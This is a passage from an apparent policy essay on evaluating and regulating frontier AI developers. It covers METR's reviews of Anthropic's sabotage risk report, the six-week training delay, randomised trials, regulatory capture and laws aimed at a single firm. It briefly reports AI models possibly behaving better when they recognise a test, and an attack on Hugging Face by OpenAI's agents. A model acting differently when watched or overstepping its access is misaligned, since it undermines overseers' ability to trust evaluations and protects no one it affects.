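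METR has still had to rely on this sort of evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in use for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had that later evidence.

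Anthropic has also had to correct its February 2026 assessment that the risk from its models was very low. It had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters against biological weapons hadn't been running there. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low. It thinks the missing filters are very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, so a record of actual harm would probably never have exposed the mistake.

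Better access helps an evaluator find gaps like this one, but it doesn't provide a counterfactual. METR's staff saw extensive internal data for their November assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Much of the most informative evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it.

### What a six-week delay achieved

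Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is an even harder case, because the company changed several things at once. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. If the next model turns out safer than the last, the delay, the reassigned employees or some unrelated improvement could be responsible.

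Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect using a computer model of AI progress. In the median result, reported in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues while the main training run waits.

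Both descriptions could be right. Waiting six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. But delaying dangerous AI by two or three days isn't the whole benefit, since Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. If the extra time prevents a rival or a foreign government from stealing the model, the benefit will be far greater than a few days' delay.

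The group also modelled a waiting period, during which a developer doesn't use its newest model for research that would make later models more capable. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

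The estimates broadly agree, but they share a model, so an error in it would affect them all. Events won't provide much of a check either. If dangerous capabilities arrive a month earlier or later than the model predicts, that error will be at least ten times as large as the estimated effect of the six-week delay.

Anthropic delayed this model without a law requiring it to, so if a future law required a six-week pause before each large training run, its supporters couldn't credit the law with every pause that followed. Even Anthropic's delay may have been partly due to the prospect of a law, because a company that expects regulation may act early to influence it.

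### Forecasts, lotteries and staggered starts

A developer could write down what it expects a measure to achieve before adopting it, so that it can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. If it tracks 20 unrelated indicators and each has a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A regulator could also score developers' forecasts over time and give more weight to forecasts from developers that are usually right.

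Only half of such a forecast can be checked, however. Suppose a developer predicts a violation rate of 6% with a new safeguard and 9% without it, then adopts the safeguard and gets 6%. It has shown that it can predict its own results, but nobody will learn whether the rate would have been 9% without the safeguard. A good record on common events is also weak evidence that someone can forecast catastrophes.

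Randomised trials inside a firm can show what would have happened without a safeguard. A developer could apply a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its sessions and compare the violation rates in the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 10% to 7%, it would need about 1,350 sessions in each half, which a large developer could collect quickly. The trial compares sessions within one firm, so it works even when there are only three or four firms.

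Such trials suit measures that a developer can switch on and off, such as a filter or a monitoring system. Turning off the safeguard against pathogen design for half of all users would be reckless, so a developer would have to test it with simulated attacks. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that this may happen more often than it believes. Changes to training are even harder to randomise, because the developer has to train a separate model for each version. Developers can do this with small models, but rarely with models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

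Amodei says Anthropic is adopting its 14-day wait "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), but the wait applies to every frontier model, so there is nothing to compare it with. Anthropic could turn it into a real trial by giving a new model immediately to 20 of 40 research teams, chosen at random, and making the other 20 wait. There are almost 138 billion ways to choose those 20 teams, so a lack of possible assignments would no longer limit the permutation test. However, the trial would relax the wait for half the teams, and teams that share code and ideas would blur the difference between the groups.

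A regulator could do something similar across firms by introducing a rule at one developer at a time, in random order. With four developers there are 24 possible orders. If improvements followed the real order more closely than any of the other 23, the p-value would be 1 in 24, or 4.2%, just below the usual 5% threshold. With three developers there are only six orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 6, or 17%.

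Regulators and evaluators have mostly covered all the leading developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. This was sensible for assessing risk, but it left no unassessed leading developer for comparison, which would help show whether an assessment changes a company's behaviour. The state laws start at different times, but they cover largely the same companies, and if a developer changes its training to satisfy California's law, the change also affects the models it offers in New York.

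If a rule were deliberately staggered, the first developer to comply would bear the expense while its rivals did not, and the public would lack the rule's protection at the last developer until the rule applied there. The last developer might also adopt the measure early, especially if it seemed to be working elsewhere, which would be good for the public but would spoil the comparison.

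## Regulatory capture when the regulator knows every firm

A regulator that can't learn much from comparisons, samples or experiments has to rely on knowing each firm well, which is possible when there are only three or four AI developers. But officials who deal with the same few companies for years may come to put those companies' interests ahead of the public's, a problem known as regulatory capture.

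Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, identify regulatory capture only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A regulator that makes a bad decision without industry influence isn't captured, and neither is one that takes a company's good advice. Capture is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is, and outsiders rarely know what the regulator would have decided without the influence.

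Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that people use the term "capture" for two situations. In the strong form, companies get something they want from regulation, such as high prices or protection from new competitors. In the weak form, the rules burden companies, but the regulator doesn't strictly enforce them. The economist George Stigler's classic theory (1971) dealt mainly with the strong form. The weak form is probably the greater danger in frontier AI, because people may believe that a safety rule protects them when nobody is enforcing it.

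### Money, outlook and information

Suppose a developer wants to cut a pathogen test from three months to six weeks, and the official who supervises the developer agrees, although six weeks is too short. It is material capture if she agrees because she hopes the company will one day hire her at several times her salary. It is cultural capture if, after years of meetings, she has come to share the company's view that delay is the real danger and finds it awkward to doubt people she likes. It is informational capture if she is impartial and wants to stay in government, but has only the company's own evidence to go on, all of which favours six weeks.

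A regulator may decide in a company's favor because she hopes to work there, is friendly with its staff, or is poorly informed. Each cause needs a different remedy. Barring her from working for the company would address only the first.

### Three firms can organise cheaply

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. If a rule would cost an industry of three equal firms $90 million a year, and a $10 million lobbying campaign would stop it, each firm would save $30 million a year, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With 900 equal firms, each would save only $100,000 a year and would prefer to let the others pay. Members of the public have even less incentive to organise. If the rule were worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people, it would do more good than harm, but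 nobody would spend much time defending it for $1.

But when there are only three large firms, people are also more likely to notice if the regulator favours one. Many journalists, campaigners and politicians follow every leading AI developer, whereas few people would notice a favour to one of 900 firms.

The firms are also rivals, and they don't all want the same rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend more. Another said some companies support regulation when a rival is doing something unpopular. Rivals can also give the regulator useful information. If developer A tells the regulator that a safeguard is impossible, developer B, which has already built it, has a strong incentive to correct A.

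Rivalry between firms protects the public much better against favouritism toward one firm than against leniency toward all of them. A rival firm has no reason to object if the regulator accepts a weak test from everyone, or if legislators cut the maximum fine. Trade associations can also make a position look like the whole industry's view, and two of the interviewees thought larger companies have more control over what these associations say.

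Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established interests that AI may threaten. A regulator captured by these interests might be too strict with developers instead of too lenient, however few developers there were.

### Where officials work next

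Beim, a former investment banker, believed that bright mid-career regulators all have some hope of a good job at a company they regulate. That hope can influence them even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and a developer would pay her $1 million. If going easy on the company raises her chance of getting the job by 5 percentage points, and she would stay for four years, her leniency raises her expected earnings by $160,000.

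An official who offends one firm in an industry of 30 still has 29 other possible employers, but in an industry of three she has only two, and they may not like strict regulators either. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there are few credible experts who have no ties to the industry and wouldn't take a job in it after leaving government. This pressure is weaker for engineers with general skills, since thousands of companies need people who can test AI systems. It is strongest for specialists in frontier model risks, whom the regulator most needs.

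The evidence on the "revolving door" between regulators and industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, which suggests that some examiners were lenient towards possible employers. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through published CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits a different explanation, that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is more valuable when enforcement is strict. Regulators who expect to be hired for that knowledge have little reason to be lenient.

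Both explanations could be true in different jobs. A patent applicant knows which examiner handled its application, while many people work on a large bank's examination. An AI developer would know its lead supervisor well, which makes the patent result more worrying. But neither study covers an industry with only three main employers.

### Learning from the people you regulate

Beim saw informational capture from inside a regulated bank. In 1979, as head of investment banking at Bankers Trust, he became interested in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which regulated his bank, asked to send a team to learn about them. Beim spent several hours explaining swaps to the officials, but they still understood them only at an elementary level compared with the bankers who traded them full time.

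Journalists later asked Beim why a regulator couldn't simply demand the information. He replied that banks do hand over a lot of data, but officials have to talk to the people involved to understand what it means, and those people explain more to officials they get along with. He saw this as part of the reason regulators defer to banks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues similarly that policymakers seek technology companies' expertise because they know how little they themselves understand.

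Closeness can also make a regulator harder to fool. An official who has read a developer's last ten risk assessments will notice if the eleventh leaves out a test. American savings institutions in a district that lost most of its examiners in 1983 took more risks and failed more often, which suggests that somewhat deferential examiners are better than too few. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially given the "stark differentials" in expertise and pay between them and developers. He still favours supervision because it lets officials build knowledge of a technology that changes too quickly for fixed rules.

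The best inside account of deference comes from the New York Fed. In 2009, its president asked Beim to work out what the bank should learn from its failure to foresee the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of its senior officials, and their report found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks". They had been less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. Staff were afraid to speak up, and according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), managers used layers of vetting to water down findings. One supervisor called this regulatory capture. Beim found a great deal of the weak form of capture, but no evidence that the New York Fed had put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

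Beim's team wrote its report on the New York Fed for internal use, which probably made people more candid. It became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis posted it online. But the team collected opinions just after the crisis, when people were looking for mistakes, and didn't compare the New York Fed with a tougher regulator. Much of the deference it found was towards superiors, so some of the timidity might have existed regardless of how many banks the staff supervised.

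### When a firm's failure is also the regulator's

A regulator that has approved the safety work of one of only three firms for years has a reason not to look too hard for problems there, because admitting that the firm is unsafe means admitting that its own judgement was wrong. A regulator of 900 firms can more easily call one dangerous firm an exception.

Japan's parliament set up a ten-person commission to investigate the March 2011 meltdowns at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which followed an earthquake and tsunami. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. It concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and NISA, the government's nuclear regulator, had amounted to regulatory capture before the accident. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made',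 says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its finding that regulators and TEPCO's management "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several chances to act.

The summary of the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* explains why TEPCO and its regulators both preferred to wait. TEPCO thought new safety rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators had committed themselves to the idea that Japan's nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to write rules that implied otherwise. The commission blamed this system more than any individual's incompetence.

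Fukushima is strong evidence that regulatory capture can contribute to a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that having few firms causes capture. Japan had about ten companies with nuclear plants, and the safety regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which might have made it lenient however many firms it oversaw. The commission that investigated the accident also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were.

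Fear of blame can also make a regulator too strict. An official who will have to answer for a disaster may prefer to delay every new model. The effect probably depends on timing, because the official is safest saying no before an approval and defending the decision afterwards. AI developers release new models every few months, so their regulator would often have a chance to tighten its requirements without disowning an earlier decision, by saying that the new model is more dangerous. Nuclear plants run for decades, so their regulators get fewer such chances.

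### Auditing the bank examiners

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well American bank regulators guard against capture, beginning with the Federal Reserve. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Fed hadn't finished its agency-wide system for managing risks, which might limit its ability to manage the risk of capture when supervising the largest banks. The Fed replied that it was already managing this risk effectively, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

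The next audit, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), covered the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had about 720 examiners for the largest national banks. Auditors interviewed 69 of the OCC's large-bank staff, studied the files of three examinations and analysed seven years of data on conflicts of interest. They found that examiners didn't have to record the internal discussions or the conversations with banks that led to important decisions, and that staff had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding after a call from a bank, an outsider might never know.

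The OCC also judged its own risk of capture by only two measures, the tone of its media coverage and how often examiners moved between banks. A regulator could be well liked, and so get favorable coverage, because it is captured.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, was supposed to review a lead examiner's old work for signs of bias if the examiner took a job at a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. But Dodd Frank Update reports that a 2020 GAO audit found the FDIC had no process for asking departing staff where they were going.

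GAO also recommended in 2024 that the FDIC require its bank examiners to rotate, after the bank failures of 2023 raised doubts about whether regulators made banks fix known problems quickly enough. The Fed and the OCC move lead examiners to a different bank every five years, but some of the FDIC's case managers can stay with one large bank for much longer (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). GAO told the FDIC's chairman in a letter of 8 June 2026 that the recommendation was still outstanding (GAO, 2026, *Priority Open Recommendations*).

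These audits show that agencies with hundreds of examiners and decades of experience find it hard to keep basic records of their dealings with the firms they oversee. They also identify safeguards the regulators lacked, but don't show that any examiner was captured or how much difference those safeguards would have made.

### Capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about AI in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most didn't believe that US AI policy was already captured, but many were concerned about the industry's influence.

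The experts mainly feared weak regulation, or none at all. Companies using regulation to keep out competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought this "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine.

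None of the interviewees suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars think bank regulators did with finance. That may only be because few officials had yet worked closely with AI companies. The interviews took place before any state laws on frontier AI existed, so they are more useful for understanding influence over lawmakers than the capture of supervisors. The researchers also chose interviewees partly through personal referrals, so the counts don't represent the whole field.

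Counting cases in news reports, like relying on 17 interviews, has limits as evidence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 articles for 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances. The list of methods is very broad and includes hyping a technology and breaking existing laws, such as those on copyright, so 249 isn't a count of captured decisions. Two people read each article separately. At first they agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 and had no method in common on 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

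The same research found ten cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official owned part of a company while in office. Six of the ten cases came from the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, and four from 75 Reuters articles chosen by a systematic search, so they don't show how common such moves are.

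Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Two of Wei and colleagues' experts independently mentioned his case. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Companies have good reasons to hire people who understand safety, and a move like hers isn't evidence of favouritism. But when the field is this small, an official who wants to keep working on frontier AI has few other employers to choose from.

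Lobbying is easier to count. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Birhane and colleagues report that a new political fund, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that suit the industry. This money is aimed at elections and legislation, but it could also affect supervisors, who depend on politicians for their budgets and powers.

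Governments also rely on outside evaluators, who can have conflicts of interest too. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates help show which developers the state laws cover, admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. OpenAI had paid for the test, could see most of the problems and solutions, and had recently announced a record score on it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material. Such ties don't show by themselves whether an evaluator is biased. METR works very closely with Anthropic and still called the evidence in Anthropic's risk report far from adequate.

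### Remedies with only three firms to rotate among

Rotation is meant to stop examiners from becoming attached to one company, and it suits an industry with many firms. The five-year limit on bank examiners' postings would be too long for AI. An official assigned to Anthropic when it was founded in 2021 wouldn't have had to move until 2026. Moving officials every 18 months would be safer, but if they need six months to get to know a company, they would spend a third of each posting learning, compared with a tenth of a five-year posting.

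If officials rotated among three developers every 18 months, each would return to her first company after four and a half years. Each would take over a company from one colleague and hand her own to another, so all of them would know that exposing a predecessor's mistakes might invite the same treatment. They would also carry one developer's secrets into the offices of its closest rivals. Rotation does nothing to stop officials from adopting an outlook that all three companies share. Some officials could instead come from aviation or nuclear safety and return there afterwards, which works however few AI developers there are. Staff who examine the same question at all three companies at once are also less likely to depend on one company's account.

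Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a company too soon after regulating it. Under the American rule that Beim described, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking a paid job at a bank they recently examined. Beim thought such rules had too many loopholes and proposed a three-year ban on working anywhere in the regulated industry. A ban limited to one company would be especially weak in frontier AI, because that company's two main rivals could offer nearly the same job. An industry-wide ban would close that gap, and three years is long enough for much of an official's technical knowledge to go out of date.

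The same ban would put off good recruits, as GAO also recognises. The government could reduce this problem by paying former officials during the ban. If four officials left each year on salaries of $200,000, a three-year ban would mean paying twelve people at any one time, or $2.4 million a year. That is a lot for a small state office but very little compared with the revenue of the companies it regulates. A small industry also makes the ban easier to enforce. The FDIC didn't know where its examiners went when they left, but an AI regulator could ask three companies to name everyone they had hired from its staff.

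Several agencies can oversee the same firms however few firms there are. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient. The difference had more to do with state examiners' concern for the local economy than with hopes of a job in banking, an explanation for which the researchers found no support.

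Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California. California's officials may worry more than New York's or the EU's about driving the companies away, so it helps that all three jurisdictions have their own laws. If each of three regulators had a 20% chance of ignoring a serious problem, and their mistakes were independent, all three would ignore it less than 1% of the time. In practice they would rely on many of the same company documents, so the true chance would be higher. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was there to check the work of the country's nuclear regulator, NISA, but it didn't prevent the Fukushima accident.

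Outside review also works with three firms, and in one respect works better, because reviewers could read the file on every major decision instead of a sample. They need complete files, including drafts, notes of calls with the company and any objections from junior staff. Extra review inside the agency can backfire, as it did at the New York Fed, where layers of managers weakened examiners' findings. The FDIC has since adopted a useful safeguard on GAO's recommendation, requiring managers in its continuous examination programme to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to its findings.

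Outside reviewers also need some way to make the regulator act on their findings. GAO can only recommend changes, and when it made nine recommendations to the OCC in 2019, the OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five.

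## Rules that in practice apply to one firm

Legislators can make favouritism harder by writing laws in general terms, so that a law applies to everyone who fits a description, such as any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. With only three or four AI developers, however, only one company may fit the description, and the law is then bespoke in practice, just as if it had named that company.

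### What makes a rule general

Suppose legislators want developer A to test whether its models could help someone make a pathogen. They could name A in the law. They could instead require the test of any developer with more than $40 billion in annual revenue, knowing that only A earns that much. Or they could require every developer to keep the risk from pathogens below a certain level, and let a regulator decide which tests each one needs.

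A law that names A will never cover another developer. The revenue threshold will also cover B if B grows enough, and will stop covering A if A shrinks enough. The risk standard covers every developer from the start, although the regulator may require much more of A than of B. Whether a rule is general is therefore better judged by whether it would apply to another firm that came to resemble the first in the relevant way than by how many firms it covers today. The $40 billion threshold does badly on this test, because revenue is a poor indicator of whether a company's model can help make a pathogen.

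General rules treat similar firms alike, and they let a company check in advance what duties it would have if it built a larger model. They also protect companies from legislators who want to help a friend or punish an enemy. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson argued in a 1949 case that officials who can choose a few people to burden escape the anger they would face if they burdened many. That protection is weaker in frontier AI, because even a rule that covers the whole industry burdens only three or four companies.

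The case for tailoring rules to each firm is that firms differ. Suppose a thorough pathogen test takes four weeks at A, eight at B and 18 at C, whose model is harder to test. A uniform rule of ten weeks, the average, would waste six weeks at A and two at B, and stop C's test eight weeks early. A uniform rule of 18 weeks would be safe but waste 24 weeks across A and B. A regulator of 900 firms has to accept errors like these, whereas a regulator of three can set a test length for each. But it would have to learn the right length for each firm, mostly from the firm itself.

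### When American law allows a rule for one

The US Constitution doesn't require laws to be general, but it forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a measure that cut off the salaries of three government employees whom some members of Congress considered subversive. The Court held that the ban protects "easily ascertainable members of a group" as well as people whom a law names. Three frontier developers are easy to identify, so replacing their names with a threshold wouldn't save a law that punished them.

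A law that singles out one person can survive a court challenge if there is a legitimate reason for doing so. After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he signed an agreement on the storage of an estimated 42 million pages of documents and 880 tape recordings. He and the government could gain access only with each other's consent, and the agreement would have allowed him to order the tapes destroyed. Congress then passed a law that named him and put the government in charge of the material. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The majority considered Nixon a "legitimate class of one" because only his papers were in immediate danger, while those of other recent presidents were already in libraries.

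Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. According to LexPlug's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, he considered the act a clear bill of attainder because it singled out one named person and deprived him of his property. The majority's view is easier to defend because Congress passed a general law in 1978 covering the records of later presidents. The special rule for Nixon therefore dealt with an emergency and didn't become the normal way to treat ex-presidents.

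Courts decide whether a law punishes by asking whether its burden resembles a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish. Companies that claim a law punishes them have usually lost. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. Kaspersky sued, and in 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian interference, not punishing the company. The court also said Congress didn't have to deal with every risky software supplier at once.

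The same court reached a similar result on TikTok in December 2024. A law passed that year named the app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. The law could apply to other foreign-controlled apps only if they met general criteria and the president first gave public notice and reported to Congress. TikTok objected that it didn't get this procedure. The court noted that the company had already negotiated with the government at length, and held that a forced sale to protect national security wasn't a punishment. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge in January 2025 and didn't rule on the attainder claim.

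President Donald Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration negotiated a sale. Naming a company in a law makes this kind of bargaining easier, because the government can relax the law for that company without having to explain what that means for anyone else.

Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, is one of the few companies to have successfully challenged a law as a bill of attainder, meaning one in which legislators find someone guilty and impose the punishment themselves. In 2000 a leak shut down its Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor, and the state legislature passed a law declaring that the company had failed to take reasonable care and barring it from charging customers for the replacement power. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002. By the same reasoning, legislators angry about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could require every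 developer to isolate its tests, but they would run a serious legal risk if they declared OpenAI negligent and set its penalty.

Some scholars think the courts care too little about whether laws are general. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* discusses a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a statute that identified a single lawsuit, over assets of Iran's central bank, by its case number. The Court called the assumption that legislation must be general "flawed". The article argues that the Constitution supports generality more than the Court allowed, for example in the principle that a legislature can't take one person's property and give it to another.

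### When an official singles out one firm

A developer is more likely to object to a regulator's decision than to a law that names it. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech*, an Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from Grace Olech in return for a water connection, although it required only 15 feet from other owners. She believed the village was retaliating for a lawsuit she had won against it. In 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a "class of one" can sue if the government treats it differently from others in a similar position without a rational reason. The village had made the same demand of some of her neighbours, but the Court said the number of people in the class didn't matter.

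Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried about turning ordinary planning disputes into constitutional cases. Later courts have avoided this by making such claims hard to win. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court heard a property partnership's complaint about half a dozen decisions by its village, including one to move a planned road. The partnership had to show that no conceivable rational reason could support the decisions, a burden the court called "a heavy lift", and it lost.

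Nahmod Law's *Class-of-One Equal Protection Claims* (2013) notes that the Supreme Court also barred government employees from bringing these claims in *Engquist* (2008). The Court reasoned that some decisions depend on judgements about individuals, so unequal results are to be expected. Its example was a police officer who can stop only some speeding drivers. A regulator might use the same argument to defend its decisions about AI developers, although *Engquist* concerned the government as an employer.

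Olech could point to other owners who had given up only 15 feet. A developer that had to run an 18-week test could point to only two or three rivals, and the regulator could nearly always justify their shorter tests by finding some difference between the models. American constitutional law would therefore protect a developer from open revenge but not from an unfair decision with a plausible explanation. It offers even less to members of the public who think a regulator has been too lenient with a developer.

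### Switzerland's rules for UBS

Until 2023, Switzerland had two banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system, UBS and Credit Suisse. That year Credit Suisse nearly collapsed, and UBS took it over with government help. A Swiss rule for such banks now applies only to UBS.

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, wants systemically important banks to hold more Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital against their foreign subsidiaries. This capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it is the first to absorb losses. The Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) uses general wording but acknowledges that "only UBS is affected to a significant extent". BAK Economics' *TBTF* (2026), a study that UBS commissioned, agrees that the measure in practice affects only UBS.

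Suppose a Swiss bank owns a foreign subsidiary worth $10 billion and must back half of that value with CET1, which is $5 billion. If the subsidiary loses $4 billion of its value, the loss comes out of the parent's capital and leaves $1 billion. The parent needs $3 billion to back half of the remaining $6 billion, so it is $2 billion short just when it may need to sell the subsidiary. If it had backed the full $10 billion, it would have $6 billion left and need $6 billion. For a loss L and a backing share b, the shortfall is

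(1 − b) × L.

This simple model leaves out much of how banks calculate their capital, but it gives a sense of what the politicians are arguing about.

| Share backed with CET1 | Where the figure comes from | Shortfall after a $4 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| About 45% | Present rules | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | September proposal in the upper house | $2 billion |
| 75% | Minority on the lower house's committee | $1 billion |
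| 80% | Larger minority on that committee | $0.8 billion |
| 90% | Upper house, and a majority of that committee | $0.4 billion |
| 100% | Federal Council | None |

UBS objected from the start. Its response to a consultation that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 called the reforms "excessive, disproportionate, not internationally aligned and not targeted", according to Private Banker International, and estimated that they would raise the bank's capital needs by $23 billion to $24 billion. Wealth and Society's *UBS backs financial stability but flags risks of proposed capital rules* reports UBS's claim that its requirements would be at least 50% higher than its competitors'. The Federal Council replied that the bank would end up with a capital ratio of about 15.5%, in line with foreign rivals. Both claims could be right, because UBS compared its requirements with those of its competitors,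 while the government compared UBS's requirements with the capital that other banks actually hold.

UBS won some concessions in April 2026, when the Federal Council dropped a plan to require full backing for deferred tax assets (future tax savings that a bank counts as assets) and softened its rules on software. The Council kept the 100% requirement for foreign subsidiaries, to be phased in over seven years, and estimated that the parent bank would need about $20 billion more CET1 capital. If the rules had applied on 1 January 2026, UBS would have been only about $9 billion short. FINMA (2026), the Swiss financial supervisor, welcomed the bill.

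A committee of the upper house, the Council of States, proposed a compromise in which CET1 would cover half the value of the subsidiaries and AT1 bonds could cover the rest, according to economiesuisse's *Banking Regulation* (2026). AT1 bonds absorb losses in a crisis but cost a bank less than shareholders' money. UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called this compromise "bearable" in Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). The full chamber rejected it on 23 September and voted 29 to 16 for 90% CET1, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS estimates that the 90% rule would add about $16 billion to the parent bank's requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*.

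On 24 November the economic committee of the National Council, the lower house, also backed 90%, by 13 votes to 12 (Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026)). The full council is due to debate the bill in December. If it agrees with the upper house, parliament will have passed the law. If not, the two houses will probably settle their differences in spring 2027. Opponents could still force a referendum.

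The rule would apply to any systemically important Swiss bank that built up large foreign subsidiaries, not just UBS, and UBS could reduce its burden by selling some of its own. It also targets a relevant risk, since losses at foreign subsidiaries were part of what went wrong at Credit Suisse. The Federal Council rejected a proposal to make such banks separate their American business, a requirement that would have been much closer to redesigning UBS by law.

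UBS's closest competitors are abroad, so Swiss politicians couldn't use the rule to favour a similar domestic rival. An AI regulator would lack this advantage, because a rule that applied to only one of three American AI developers would help the other two.

### Moving a threshold from three firms to two

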